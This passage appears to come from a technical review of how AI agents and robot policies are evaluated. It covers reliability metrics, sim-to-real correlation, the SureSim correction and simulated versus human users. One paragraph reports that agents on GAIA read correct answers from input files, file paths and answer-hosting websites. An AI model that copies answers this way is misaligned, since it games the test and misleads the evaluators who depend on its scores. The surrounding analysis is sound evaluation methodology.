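Two metrics compare the agent's actions between runs, and each averages over all pairs of runs of a task. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, and equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The second compares the order of the actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose that in one run an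 agent looks up a booking, searches for flights and changes the booking, and in another it searches for flights before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is the same, so the first metric is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each sequence has three actions, so the second is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

To measure resource consistency, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the amount used of each resource, such as money, time or tool calls, by its mean. The score is e⁻ʳ, where r is the average of these ratios. A score of 0.61 means that the standard deviation is, on average, about half the mean.

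Consistent actions make an agent easier to audit, but an agent that tries several approaches may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. The researchers suggest leaving the action metrics out of the total when varied actions are desirable.

### A bias in outcome consistency

Agent Y's true outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. But five runs give an average of 0.49. By chance, Y will succeed all five times on 33% of the tasks, and each of those scores a perfect 1. In general, if the true consistency is C, the expected score from K runs is:

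C + (1 − C) / K

An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of zero, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. Using 20 runs instead of five would lower Y's expected score from 0.49 to 0.39, although Y itself is unchanged.

An earlier version of the formula was worse. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that that version gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split. The researchers replaced the formula after readers pointed out the mistake. They say the new one is right for their purpose, which is to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate a wider population.

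That is a reasonable way to describe a test, but users of an agent want to know about future runs. They can remove the bias by converting a score S from K runs to (K × S − 1) / (K − 1). For five runs, this turns 0.49 back into 0.36. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of agents if all have the same number of runs.

The old scores are still informative because they are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The values in Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* seem to be of this kind, since each equals a whole number of tasks divided by 26. One agent has an average success rate of 65.4% and a score of 0.31, which is 8 of the 26 tasks. Even if all five runs succeeded on those 8 tasks, its pass^5 would be only 31%.

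### Faults, changed interfaces and rewordings

The robustness metrics compare the average success rate under a disturbance with the rate under normal conditions:

robustness = min(success rate with the disturbance / normal success rate, 1)

The researchers applied three disturbances. They made tools fail, for instance through timeouts and server errors. They changed the interface without changing its content, for instance by renaming data fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also had a language model, GPT-4o, reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

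Because the metric is a ratio, an agent that solves 10% of tasks with or without faults scores 1. The ratio can also hide large changes in which tasks the agent solves. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 in the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 in another, its robustness is 1, even though a task-by-task comparison would show that 40 of the 100 outcomes changed.

Capping the ratio at 1 also makes the score slightly too low for an agent that the disturbance does not affect. Suppose such an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of the 26 tau-bench tasks, with five runs per task in each condition. The ratio will vary by chance by about 6 points around 1. The cap lowers any ratio above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average score is about 0.98. Small differences between agents near the top of the scale therefore mean little.

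The fault test exposes the agent to few faults. The test software starts a fault on 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault reaches the agent only if all three attempts fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 calls, the agent has roughly a one in three chance of encountering any fault.

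Rewording can change the difficulty of a task. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other rewordings may lose a detail that the agent needs. The score therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o preserved the meaning.

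### Why safety has its own score

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers leave out safety because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm. Another language model reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as an incorrect refund or a missing identity check. The safety score is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

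Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Because this formula also averages, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. An evaluator should therefore look at frequency and severity separately.

The severity weights are also lenient. The judging model rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions class 6 to 8 as high severity, giving exposure of personal data as an example. But the metric counts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so such an exposure gets a weight of 0.5.

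### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require steps such as searching the web, reading files and running code. Each model attempted each task five times.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and changes in server load. Users cannot change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so those models' runs may have included more randomness. Agents that run at a higher temperature in practice may be less consistent than they were in these tests.

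The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents. The first column comes from the tracker and appears to average the two benchmarks, while the second comes from Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Metric | Both benchmarks | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 16.7–80.0% | 12.9–79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.84 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.71–0.90 |
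| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.53–0.79 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68–0.81 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.82–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76–0.96 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69–0.87 | 0.69–0.85 |

Corrected for the bias, outcome consistency on both benchmarks ranges from about 0.44 to 0.84. A high score does not always mean good performance. On GAIA, the agents with the lowest success rate (12.9%) and the highest (79.2%) both score 0.84. Even an agent with the same 12.9% chance of success on every task would score about 0.64 from five runs, because most of its runs would fail.

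This may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but the results of a model that fails most tasks also can't vary as much.

Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Part of this gap comes from the metrics themselves, since two runs with the same sequence of action types must also have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

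Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, but only two do for robustness to rewording. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in phrasing. The fault test was mild, which probably explains some of the difference. Rewording caused larger drops on GAIA than on tau-bench. The researchers attribute this to tau-bench allowing only a narrow range of actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the task can lead to a completely different search.

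**Predictability and safety.** Newer models generally state their confidence more accurately on average, but they are not consistently better at identifying which tasks they failed, and on GAIA some recent models are worse. Newer models also commit fewer violations, and wrong charges and refunds are still the most common.

The researchers conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen steadily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026.

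How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how one measures the gap. The least reliable agent on the tracker has a success rate of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the most reliable has 74.6% and 0.87. The second agent is 58 points higher in accuracy and only 18 points higher in reliability. But the first agent had less room to improve in reliability, partly because its robustness was already 0.92. As a share of the possible improvement over the first agent, the second agent's gain is 70% in success rate and 58% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than in the raw scores.

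The researchers found that agents running GAIA could read the correct answer in an input file, see the benchmark's name in a file path and visit websites that host copies of the answers. An agent that copies an answer can succeed every time, so these leaks can increase consistency as well as accuracy. For the final results, the researchers cleaned the files and blocked common copies of the answers.

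### Whether reliability follows from capability

One might object that reliability need not be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that solves every task every time is perfectly consistent and can accurately report full confidence.

The researchers accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that benchmark designers keep introducing harder tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the researchers' data, for example, one agent has a success rate of 30.8% on GAIA and an outcome consistency of 0.73, while another has a success rate of 33.2% and an outcome consistency of 0.58.

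The objection holds only when an agent's average success rate is close to 100%, and it must be closer the more times in a row the agent has to succeed. With an average of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so it can't be estimated well from the average. With an average of 99%, pass^5 is between 95% and 99%, and measuring reliability separately adds little. But if a company needs the same task to work 100 times in a row, an agent with a 99% average could have a pass^100 anywhere from 37% to 99%.

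### Agents that solve a task only some of the time

Lee measured how common this inconsistency is, using records from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software such as Gmail and Kubernetes. The records cover 22 models with three runs per task. The best of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded 38.6% of the time, and newer models would probably do better. Of the 2,286 pairs of a model and a task with all three runs:

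- 286 (12.5%) succeeded every time.
- 515 (22.5%) succeeded once or twice.
- 1,485 (65.0%) never succeeded.

Pass^3 is 12.5%, pass@3 is 35.0%, and the average success rate is 23.6%. Of the 801 pairs with at least one success, 64% also had at least one failure.

Lee then compared the successful and failed runs within the mixed pairs, which holds the model and the task fixed. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the model being scored. He scored each run by its overlap with this list, from 0 to 1. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.077. There was no clear gap in the first half of the runs. After a call to a tool that was not on the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

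Lee concludes that gradual drift away from the usual tools causes many failures. The comparison rules out differences between models and tasks as explanations, but the causal claim is weaker than he suggests. A run may go wrong for another reason, such as a mistyped search, and the agent may then try unusual tools to recover. In that case, the unusual tools are a symptom of the failure. The late appearance of the gap fits both explanations equally well.

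Even as a symptom, low overlap can be a useful warning. Lee estimates that if the third of runs with the lowest overlap were restarted three-quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. The estimate is based on past records and assumes that the agent can safely start again. An airline agent that has already issued a refund would first have to undo it, or it might pay the customer twice.

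## Testing in a simulator and checking the simulator against reality

The consistency and robustness figures for language-model agents come from hundreds of runs, which a computer can do unattended. But when a robot arm is tested, someone has to watch it, put the objects back after each attempt and grade the result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from a small number of real trials, such as 20 to 40. If the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 30 trials has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is too large to tell most competing policies apart.

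A simulator can run the same policy thousands of times. But its friction, contact forces, lighting and textures differ somewhat from the real ones, so a policy may score differently in the simulator than on the real robot. An evaluator can measure this difference, called the sim-to-real gap, by running the same policies on both.

### Four figures for comparing simulated and real scores

Abhishek Kadian and colleagues proposed such a check in 2019 for robots that navigate buildings. They scored policies in simulation and in reality, and called the correlation between the two sets of scores the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues applied the idea to robot arms in SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real tasks, and added a measure of how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are.

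Later studies mostly use four measures. Sᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, Rᵢ is its real score, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages of these scores over all N policies.

- The Pearson correlation, r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²], is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
- The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same formula applied to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. It is 1 if the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.
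- The mean bias error, which Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, use for surgical robots, is (1/N) Σ(Sᵢ − Rᵢ). It is positive if the simulator is too generous on average.
- The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, is the measure from SIMPLER. For each policy, the evaluator finds all the other policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference in real scores among these pairs (or zero if there are none). The MMRV is the average of these numbers over all policies.

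Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 50% and 30% of the time on the real robot, and 90%, 70% and 50% of the time in the simulator. Both correlations are 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the mean bias error is 20 percentage points. A team could safely use this simulator to choose the best policy. But if users require a success rate of 80%, that policy passes in the simulator and fails on the real robot. Any figure that depends on the level of the scores, such as the share of environments where a policy scores above a threshold or the model error it can tolerate, would also be too favourable.

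Suppose policies P, Q and R succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time in reality, but the simulator predicts 60%, 20% and 50%. It ranks R above Q, although Q is 40 points better. The largest rank violation is 0 for P and 0.40 for both Q and R, so the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 0.80 / 3, or 0.267. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, the Pearson correlation is −0.09 and the mean bias error is −17 points. If Q's real success rate were 35%, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would be only 0.033, because Q would be only five points better than R.

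A simulator with a poor MMRV can still rank the best policy first, as it does in this example. When it ranks the wrong policy first, the regret from choosing that policy counts at least twice in the MMRV, once for the chosen policy and once for the best one. The regret is therefore at most N/2 times the MMRV, if no two policies tie. With eight policies, even an MMRV of 0.03 allows a regret of up to 12 percentage points.

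A different weakness of the mean bias error is that opposite errors cancel. A simulator that overrates one policy by 20 points and underrates another by 20 has a mean bias error of zero across the two.

### Simulators built from scans of real scenes

Many older simulators look little like the places where robots work. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds each simulated scene from a video of the real one. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into many small coloured disks that a computer can render realistically from any angle. The software also extracts a solid surface so a physics engine can calculate contacts. A generative model makes 3D objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

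The researchers tested vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They used six tasks at two institutions, such as stacking blocks and putting scissors in a container, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per policy and task. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 across tasks, and the lowest was 0.81. The paper names four policies in its text but five in its list of settings, so each task's correlation is based on at most five points.

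For comparison, Jain and colleagues trained the same policies for LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that does not copy the real scenes. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. A simulator that is too easy is as useless for ranking policies as a test so hard that every policy fails.

### Learned video simulators

A video world model takes the latest camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that would follow, without using a physics engine. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Researchers can therefore test a policy on a pile of beans, a rope or soft tissue without writing equations for how these behave. But each generated image becomes an input for the next one, so small errors can build up.

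Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, reduce this problem by adding a little noise to the earlier images during training, so that the model learns to continue from imperfect ones. Their simulator ran for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it on recordings from six real tasks, including routing a rope and sweeping a pile, and from one task in a conventional simulator. They compared policies across several tasks and stages of training and report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

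Zbinden and colleagues trained a video model to simulate the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical research robot. They compared three kinds of policy on four tabletop tasks, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot, with ten real runs per policy and task. They started each simulated run from the first image of a real run and repeated it with three random seeds. Simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated, but with ten runs, each real success rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Their comparison on pig gallbladders is preliminary.

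A person or a program also has to judge whether the robot in the generated video succeeded. Zbinden and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,310 labelled clips to do this, so their simulated success rate contains the errors of both the video model and the classifier. In a preliminary experiment, they also found that recordings of failures are important for training the video model, which fits the earlier evidence that learned models reproduce failures poorly. A model trained mostly on successful needle grasps may well generate another success after a clumsy movement.

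*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation. It took the starting images from RoboArena, a project in which a network of evaluators tests VLAs on real robots, and ran eight of RoboArena's policies in a video model. A language model, GPT-4o, graded the 4,186 generated videos. The average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the scores on RoboArena's leaderboard. The Spearman correlation is close to the 0.976 that a simulator would get if its ranking differed from the leaderboard's only by swapping one pair of neighbouring policies.

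The judge grades each video from 0 to 5 and gives partial credit when the video model fails. A policy gets 3 points if the object vanishes as the robot first touches it, and 2 if the robot only moves near the object. This avoids penalizing a policy for the simulator's mistakes, but the grades are not success rates, so a team cannot use them to estimate how often a robot will complete its task. When Jeon and colleagues used the success rate instead, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 for the grades and 0.876 for the success rate.

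### How a correlation can look better than the simulator

Correlations from a few policies are very uncertain. If simulated and real scores are unrelated and both follow a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9 occurs by chance 14% of the time with three policies, 5% with four, 2% with five and about 0.1% with eight. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.81 from five policies, and from 0.94 to 0.998 for Jeon and colleagues' correlation of 0.989 from eight. Running each policy more often does not remove this uncertainty, because each policy contributes only one point to the correlation.

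A wide spread of skill also raises the correlation. Suppose the simulator misjudges each policy by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the policies' real success rates have standard deviation τ, and the evaluator knows the real rates exactly. The expected correlation is then roughly:

r = τ / √(τ² + σ²)

With a typical error of 5 points and policies that range from very poor to excellent (τ = 25 points), r is 0.98. If the policies perform similarly (τ = 3 points), r is 0.51, although the simulator is just as accurate. Developers choosing between two recent versions of a policy usually face the second case. Tests that include early stages of training, when a policy can barely do the task, are likely to have a wide spread.

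Noise in the real scores, by contrast, lowers the correlation. With 20 real runs per policy, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so even a perfect simulator would have an expected correlation of only about 0.26 with the measured scores of those close rivals. A low correlation may therefore result from too few real trials rather than a poor simulator.

Pooling results across tasks can hide the fact that a simulator ranks policies backwards. Suppose two policies succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 30% and 20% on a hard one. In the simulator, they succeed 80% and 90% of the time on the easy task, and 20% and 30% on the hard one. The simulator ranks the wrong policy first on both tasks, but the correlation over all four points is 0.95 because it correctly reproduces the large difference in difficulty between the tasks. An evaluator should calculate the correlation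 for each task separately, as Jain and colleagues did, or average each policy's score over the same tasks before comparing policies.

Another experiment by Jeon and colleagues illustrates a limit of averaging over tasks. They edited RoboArena's starting images to show eight extreme settings, including a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and the inside of a spacecraft, and ran the policies again from 746 of these images. The policies' scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. The researchers suggest that teams could evaluate policies this way before sending robots to such places. But the leaderboard scores came from real trials in RoboArena's original settings. The result probably shows that better policies score higher almost anywhere in the video model. Only trials in a real mine could test whether the simulated mine resembles it.

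### Three simulators and the same five policies

A comparison on shared tasks is more informative than correlations from separate studies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators (SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM). The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction or the objects themselves. They made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, with five real runs for each combination of policy, task and change. A policy's real score for one kind of change therefore comes from about 45 runs and has a standard error of up to 7 points.

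The table shows averages over the kinds of change. SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects and lacks two of the tasks. The last column, derived from the published rankings, gives the number of kinds of change for which the simulator ranked the best policy first.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV | Best policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
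| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |

REALM has the best averages, but VLA-Arena was just as good at finding the best policy. The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the wording changed (ρ = 1), but its ranking was uncorrelated with the real one when the appearance changed (ρ = 0). With only five policies, a random ranking reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the order of the simulators could easily change with other policies. The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking.

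They also checked whether the simulators show which changes do the most damage. For each policy, they rescaled the drop in performance so that the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.00, moved objects 0.68, rewording 0.24 and changed appearance 0.01. REALM put the four in the same order. In VLA-Arena, moved objects scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would probably have worked on the wrong weakness, even though the simulator ranked policies fairly well. Part of this difference may be because the researchers used each simulator's own set of unfamiliar objects.

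### Training policies to suit the simulator

A VLA trained on real images may fail in a simulator just because the simulated images look slightly different from real ones. Jain and colleagues isolated this effect by mixing real and simulated parts in the same run. Performance dropped by about 25% across three tasks when the policy received simulated images and the robot moved for real, but it did not drop when the policy received real images and the robot followed simulated motion.

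They therefore trained every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations before testing it. The demonstrations came from 15 other scenes, with none of the test objects, so the training helped the policies interpret simulated images without teaching them the test tasks. Without it, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also trained the policies on simulated demonstrations, but used demonstrations of the test tasks themselves. REALM's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and its MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015.

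More training does not always help. In REALM, ten demonstrations per task gave the best match with reality. With 20, the simulator was worse than with no training at showing which changes do the most damage, probably because the policies had memorized the tasks and no longer responded normally to changes. Jain and colleagues also found that too many training steps reduced the correlation.

The improvement has two drawbacks. First, the simulator now scores a retrained copy of the policy, so if the original goes onto the robot, the evaluator has to assume that the extra training affected every policy in much the same way. Second, a team that tries several amounts of training and keeps the one that best matches its real trials will tend to overestimate the correlation (the optimizer's curse), unless it checks that amount against new policies and new real trials.

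### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

Correlations show how far to trust a simulator, but they don't provide a corrected score. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, produces one using prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few accurate measurements with many easily produced predictions. In astronomy, for example, people might classify a few hundred photographs of galaxies while a program classifies those and many more. The photographs classified by both show how far off the program is on average.

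For a robot, the evaluator runs the policy in n real environments and in a simulated copy of each. An environment here includes the object, its position and the lighting. The evaluator then runs N further simulations without real counterparts. If Yᵢ is the real score in environment i and fᵢ is the score in its simulated copy, the estimate of the real success rate is:

estimate = (average f in the N further simulations) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ in the n pairs)

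Suppose a team runs 100 trials both in reality and in the simulator, and the policy succeeds in 60% of the real trials and 75% of the simulated ones. In 1,000 further simulations, it succeeds 78% of the time. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 15 percentage points in the paired trials, so the estimated real success rate is 78 − 15, or 63%.

The team can also get this figure by starting from the real result, 60%, and adding the 3 points by which the further simulations (78%) exceed the paired ones (75%). The simulator's bias cancels out in that difference, so it doesn't need to predict the policy's success rate accurately. It is used only to estimate whether the 100 real environments happened to be easier or harder than usual. Here they seem to have been slightly harder, so the team raises its estimate.

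This works only if the simulator can tell easy environments from hard ones, which depends on how often the two results in a pair agree. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N

If 19 of the 100 pairs disagree, the policy succeeded only in the simulator in 17 of them and only in reality in two, because the simulator had 15 more successes. The variance of Y − f is then 0.19 − 0.15², or 0.1675, and the variance of f is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.1716. The combined estimate therefore has a variance of 0.00185 and a standard error of 4.3 points. The 100 real trials alone have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 0.0024, and a standard error of 4.9 points. The combined estimate is about as precise as 130 real trials.

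| Pairs that disagree | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.8 | 166 |
| 19 | 4.3 | 130 |
| 25 | 4.9 | 98 |
| 35 | 5.9 | 70 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 44 |

With 25 or more disagreements, the team would do better to ignore the simulator. With 55, using it loses as much precision as discarding more than half of the real trials. More simulations cannot fix this, because they reduce only the second term of the variance. Even with 19 disagreements, an unlimited number of simulations would make the estimate only as precise as one from 143 real trials, up from 130.

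A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be useless for this correction. The correlations in the earlier studies compare the average scores of different policies, while SureSim requires agreement between individual simulated and real trials of a single policy. Suppose each policy has the same success rate in the simulator as in reality, but whether a simulated run succeeds is independent of whether the paired real run does. The correlation across policies is then 1, but for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, 48% of the pairs will disagree, and Y − f will have twice the variance of the real scores.

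### Results from a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they took over 2,100 objects from an existing library. A score of 1 meant success, and partial progress earned partial credit. The table shows average results for 60 pairs.

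| Policy and starting positions | Correlation within pairs | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of Y − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| General policy (π0), four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| General policy (π0), three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

To get an equally narrow confidence interval, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone for the tomato policy, and over 20% fewer for the general policy with four starting positions. Each of the 60 real scores for the tomato policy was an average of five runs with the same object, so the 60 pairs required 300 physical runs.

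The variance for the tomato policy falls by almost half, which suggests larger savings. The method probably gives up some of this gain to guarantee that the interval contains the true average with the stated probability, even for small samples. A rival method, control variates, uses the measured correlation to set the simulator's weight. It gave narrow intervals at the 90% level, but at stricter levels it was no better than real trials alone. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the researchers added simulations.

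SureSim did not help with the three easier positions. The policy almost always succeeded there, so the real scores had almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The simulator occasionally showed a failure where the policy really succeeded, which only added noise. The method is therefore least useful for very reliable systems, whose rare failures are often what an evaluator most wants to count.

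A team can improve the agreement between simulated and real results without more real trials. Policies that involve chance may act differently in two runs from the same position, so Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in reality and in the simulator. For each real starting position, they also averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions within a square 2 centimetres wide. A single simulated run may fail because of a tiny difference in position, while the average shows whether that part of the table is difficult.

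### What the correction assumes about sampling

The guarantee holds only if the evaluator draws all the environments independently from the distribution whose average success rate they want to know, and chooses at random which of those environments to test for real. If staff pick the easiest objects for the real trials because those are quicker to reset, the pairs will show the simulator's error only on easy objects, and the error may differ on hard ones.

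In the worked example, raising the estimate from 60% to 63% depends entirely on this assumption. The further simulations may have succeeded more often than the paired ones because the real environments were unusually hard. But if they succeeded more often because the library contained simpler objects, the correct estimate is 60%, and more simulations would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure.

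Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only approximate the ideal. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so their paired and additional simulations used objects from different sources. They removed library objects that had no counterpart among the real ones. Even so, the general policy with four starting positions averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. SureSim treats this difference as chance and, by the formula above, lowers the estimate of the real score from 0.825 to 0.777. If the library objects were harder or had worse 3D models, the lower estimate is wrong for the real objects.

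An evaluator can check for this by comparing the simulated scores of the two groups before using the correction. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the groups probably do not come from the same distribution. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to list all the environments first, simulate every one, and then randomly choose which ones to use for real trials. This also lets the evaluator use a variant of the formula that averages over all the simulations, including the paired ones. In the worked example, the variant gives 62.7%.

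The correction also applies only to the policy that produced the pairs. A new version may exploit a simulator flaw that the old one never encountered, which would make the 15-point correction too small. Each new version needs its own real trials, although a team can use the simulator to choose which versions to test in reality.

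## Testing language-model agents with simulated users and isolated test systems

Testing an agent that changes airline bookings requires a simulated customer, simulated tools such as the bookings database, and software that decides whether the agent succeeded. The evaluator makes assumptions about the users and the tools, and also assumes that nothing the agent does during the test can affect the outside world. All three kinds of assumption have failed in recent tests.

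### Simulated customers and people in four countries

In most tests of customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer, working from a written goal. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on tau-bench's retail tasks, always with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first changed only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulated customers, a 9-point difference in success rate could come from the customers alone. They could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in its training data.

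People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 of the tasks. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five runs the agent had completed when GPT-4o played the customer. The Americans described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four tasks.

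The agent's average success rate on these tasks is 50% with the simulated customer, by construction, and was 45.2% with the American participants. The differences were larger at some difficulty levels. The agent completed the hardest tasks 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulated customer. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average absolute difference across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points. Seshadri and colleagues call this a calibration error, although it compares two sets of success rates and involves no stated confidence.

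| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, SAE, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50% is about right for SAE speakers and 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. This gap between the dialect groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, though only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. The differences between countries were not significant.

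Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five has often been unlucky, and will do better on new runs even with the same simulated customer. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the agent will succeed on about 14% of new runs of the tasks it failed all five times, and a simulated customer identical to a real one would still show a calibration error of about 9 points. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups of people, but it does affect the result that 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level when the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite. On the same assumption, about 11 would change level without the new instruction.

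The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the user alone for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A team that relied on simulation might therefore work on the agent's execution and neglect its handling of vague or partial requests. But some of the failures with people probably come from role-play. A real customer asks for the lamp they want, but a participant can misread the script and ask for the wrong one, which the software records as a failure.

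Seshadri and colleagues accept that simulated users make testing cheaper, but do not consider them enough on their own. They recommend using several models to simulate users and checking the results against a varied group of people.

### A comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people

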